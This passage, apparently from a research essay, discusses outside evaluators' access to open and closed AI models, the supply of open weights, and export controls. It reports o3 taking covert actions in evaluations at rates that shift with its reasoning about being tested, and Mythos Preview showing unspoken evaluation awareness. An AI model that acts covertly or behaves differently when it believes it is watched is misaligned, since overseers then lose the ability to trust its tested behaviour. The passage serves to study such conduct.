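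### Studying open models or opening closed ones

The case for relying on open weights is partly practical. Anyone can repeat an experiment without permission, and the provider can't change or withdraw the model partway through it. AISI cites stability and access to internals as benefits of open weights, which its own Model Transparency team depends on.

Applying a lesson about method to another model also requires much less similarity between the two models than applying a lesson about mechanisms does. For example, the bookshelf result casts doubt on the random vectors that Anthropic used as a control, and this doubt doesn't depend on the open model closely resembling Anthropic's.

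Whether a particular model hides a goal depends on that model's weights. Apollo Research, which tests models for the frontier labs before release, argues that outside evaluators now need access to the closed systems themselves, because text-only results are unreliable when models recognise that they are being tested. It asks for the raw chain of thought, permission to fine-tune, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and intermediate activations. If a company steers its model to suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the equivalent. More generally, it argues that external evaluators should get whatever access the internal ones had, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

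Two of Apollo's examples are hard for outside researchers to reproduce. In Apollo's work with OpenAI, o3 took covert actions in 13.2% of cases, and in 24.2% once the researchers removed its reasoning about being evaluated. Adding such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to eight open models and found no change on their alignment benchmark, where the models already rarely misbehaved. The tests are too different to show that o3 is unusual, but someone with only the open results might have concluded that reasoning about being evaluated hardly affects behavior.

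The other example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being evaluated in 0.8% of cases, while probes and a tool that translates activations into words found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5%. Apollo treats this as a demonstration of what deeper access can find, and it may be one. But Donnelly and colleagues tried probes built from contrasting prompts on a model whose recognition of tests they could verify, and the probes did no better than chance. The 6.5% figure therefore needs an independent check. Only people with access to Mythos Preview's activations can do that, which is perhaps a better argument for Apollo's proposal than the figure itself.

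Companies worry about theft. Apollo suggests protected, isolated environments for the most sensitive work, and Bau's proposal to limit how much data can leave the host would fit this well. The distillation dispute makes the problem harder because raw reasoning, the first item on Apollo's list, is also what Anthropic accuses Moonshot of trying to reconstruct. Even a company that trusts an evaluator may fear that transcripts will leak, so it might agree more readily to experiments that return a score than to ones that return text.

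According to Apollo, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already counts activations and gradients, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for a company's own evaluators. Apollo wants governments to set a comparable standard for external evaluators. Until they do, outsiders can develop and criticise methods on open models, but they have to rely on the closed companies' own reports for results on Claude, GPT and Gemini.

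### Whether frontier-class weights will keep appearing

Open models were released frequently in late 2026, most recently Amazon's Ergo on 1 December. Mozilla notes that a major American lab returned to open weights over the summer and that Washington debated a ban but decided against it. Mozilla also estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though this extrapolates from a short trend.

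Some companies that publish model weights withhold those of their best models. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an interface, although Alibaba publishes the weights of many smaller models. It also lists Muse Spark this way, a model from Meta, which published the weights of Llama-3.1-405B and Llama 4 Maverick. If more developers do this, researchers will still get new weights, but only for each company's less capable models.

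Governments could also slow the supply of open models. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so it shouldn't affect research on Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4, but the exemption may not cover models that have yet to be released. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that some future releases may need approval. A two-month wait for a licence would matter a good deal when the lag is only four months. DeepSeek also now approves the release of weights separately, which could add further delay.

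The pressure to restrict releases will probably grow as models become more capable. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. AISI points out that developers of open models can't monitor misuse or withdraw a model after release. Because a release can't be withdrawn, researchers can also keep working on any weights they have already downloaded.

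If American companies stop Chinese labs from collecting their models' answers for distillation, the effect on interpretability research could be mixed. Open models may fall further behind in ability, but any behaviours they still share with Claude or GPT would be less likely to be copies, and so would be better evidence of what training models of this kind produces in general.
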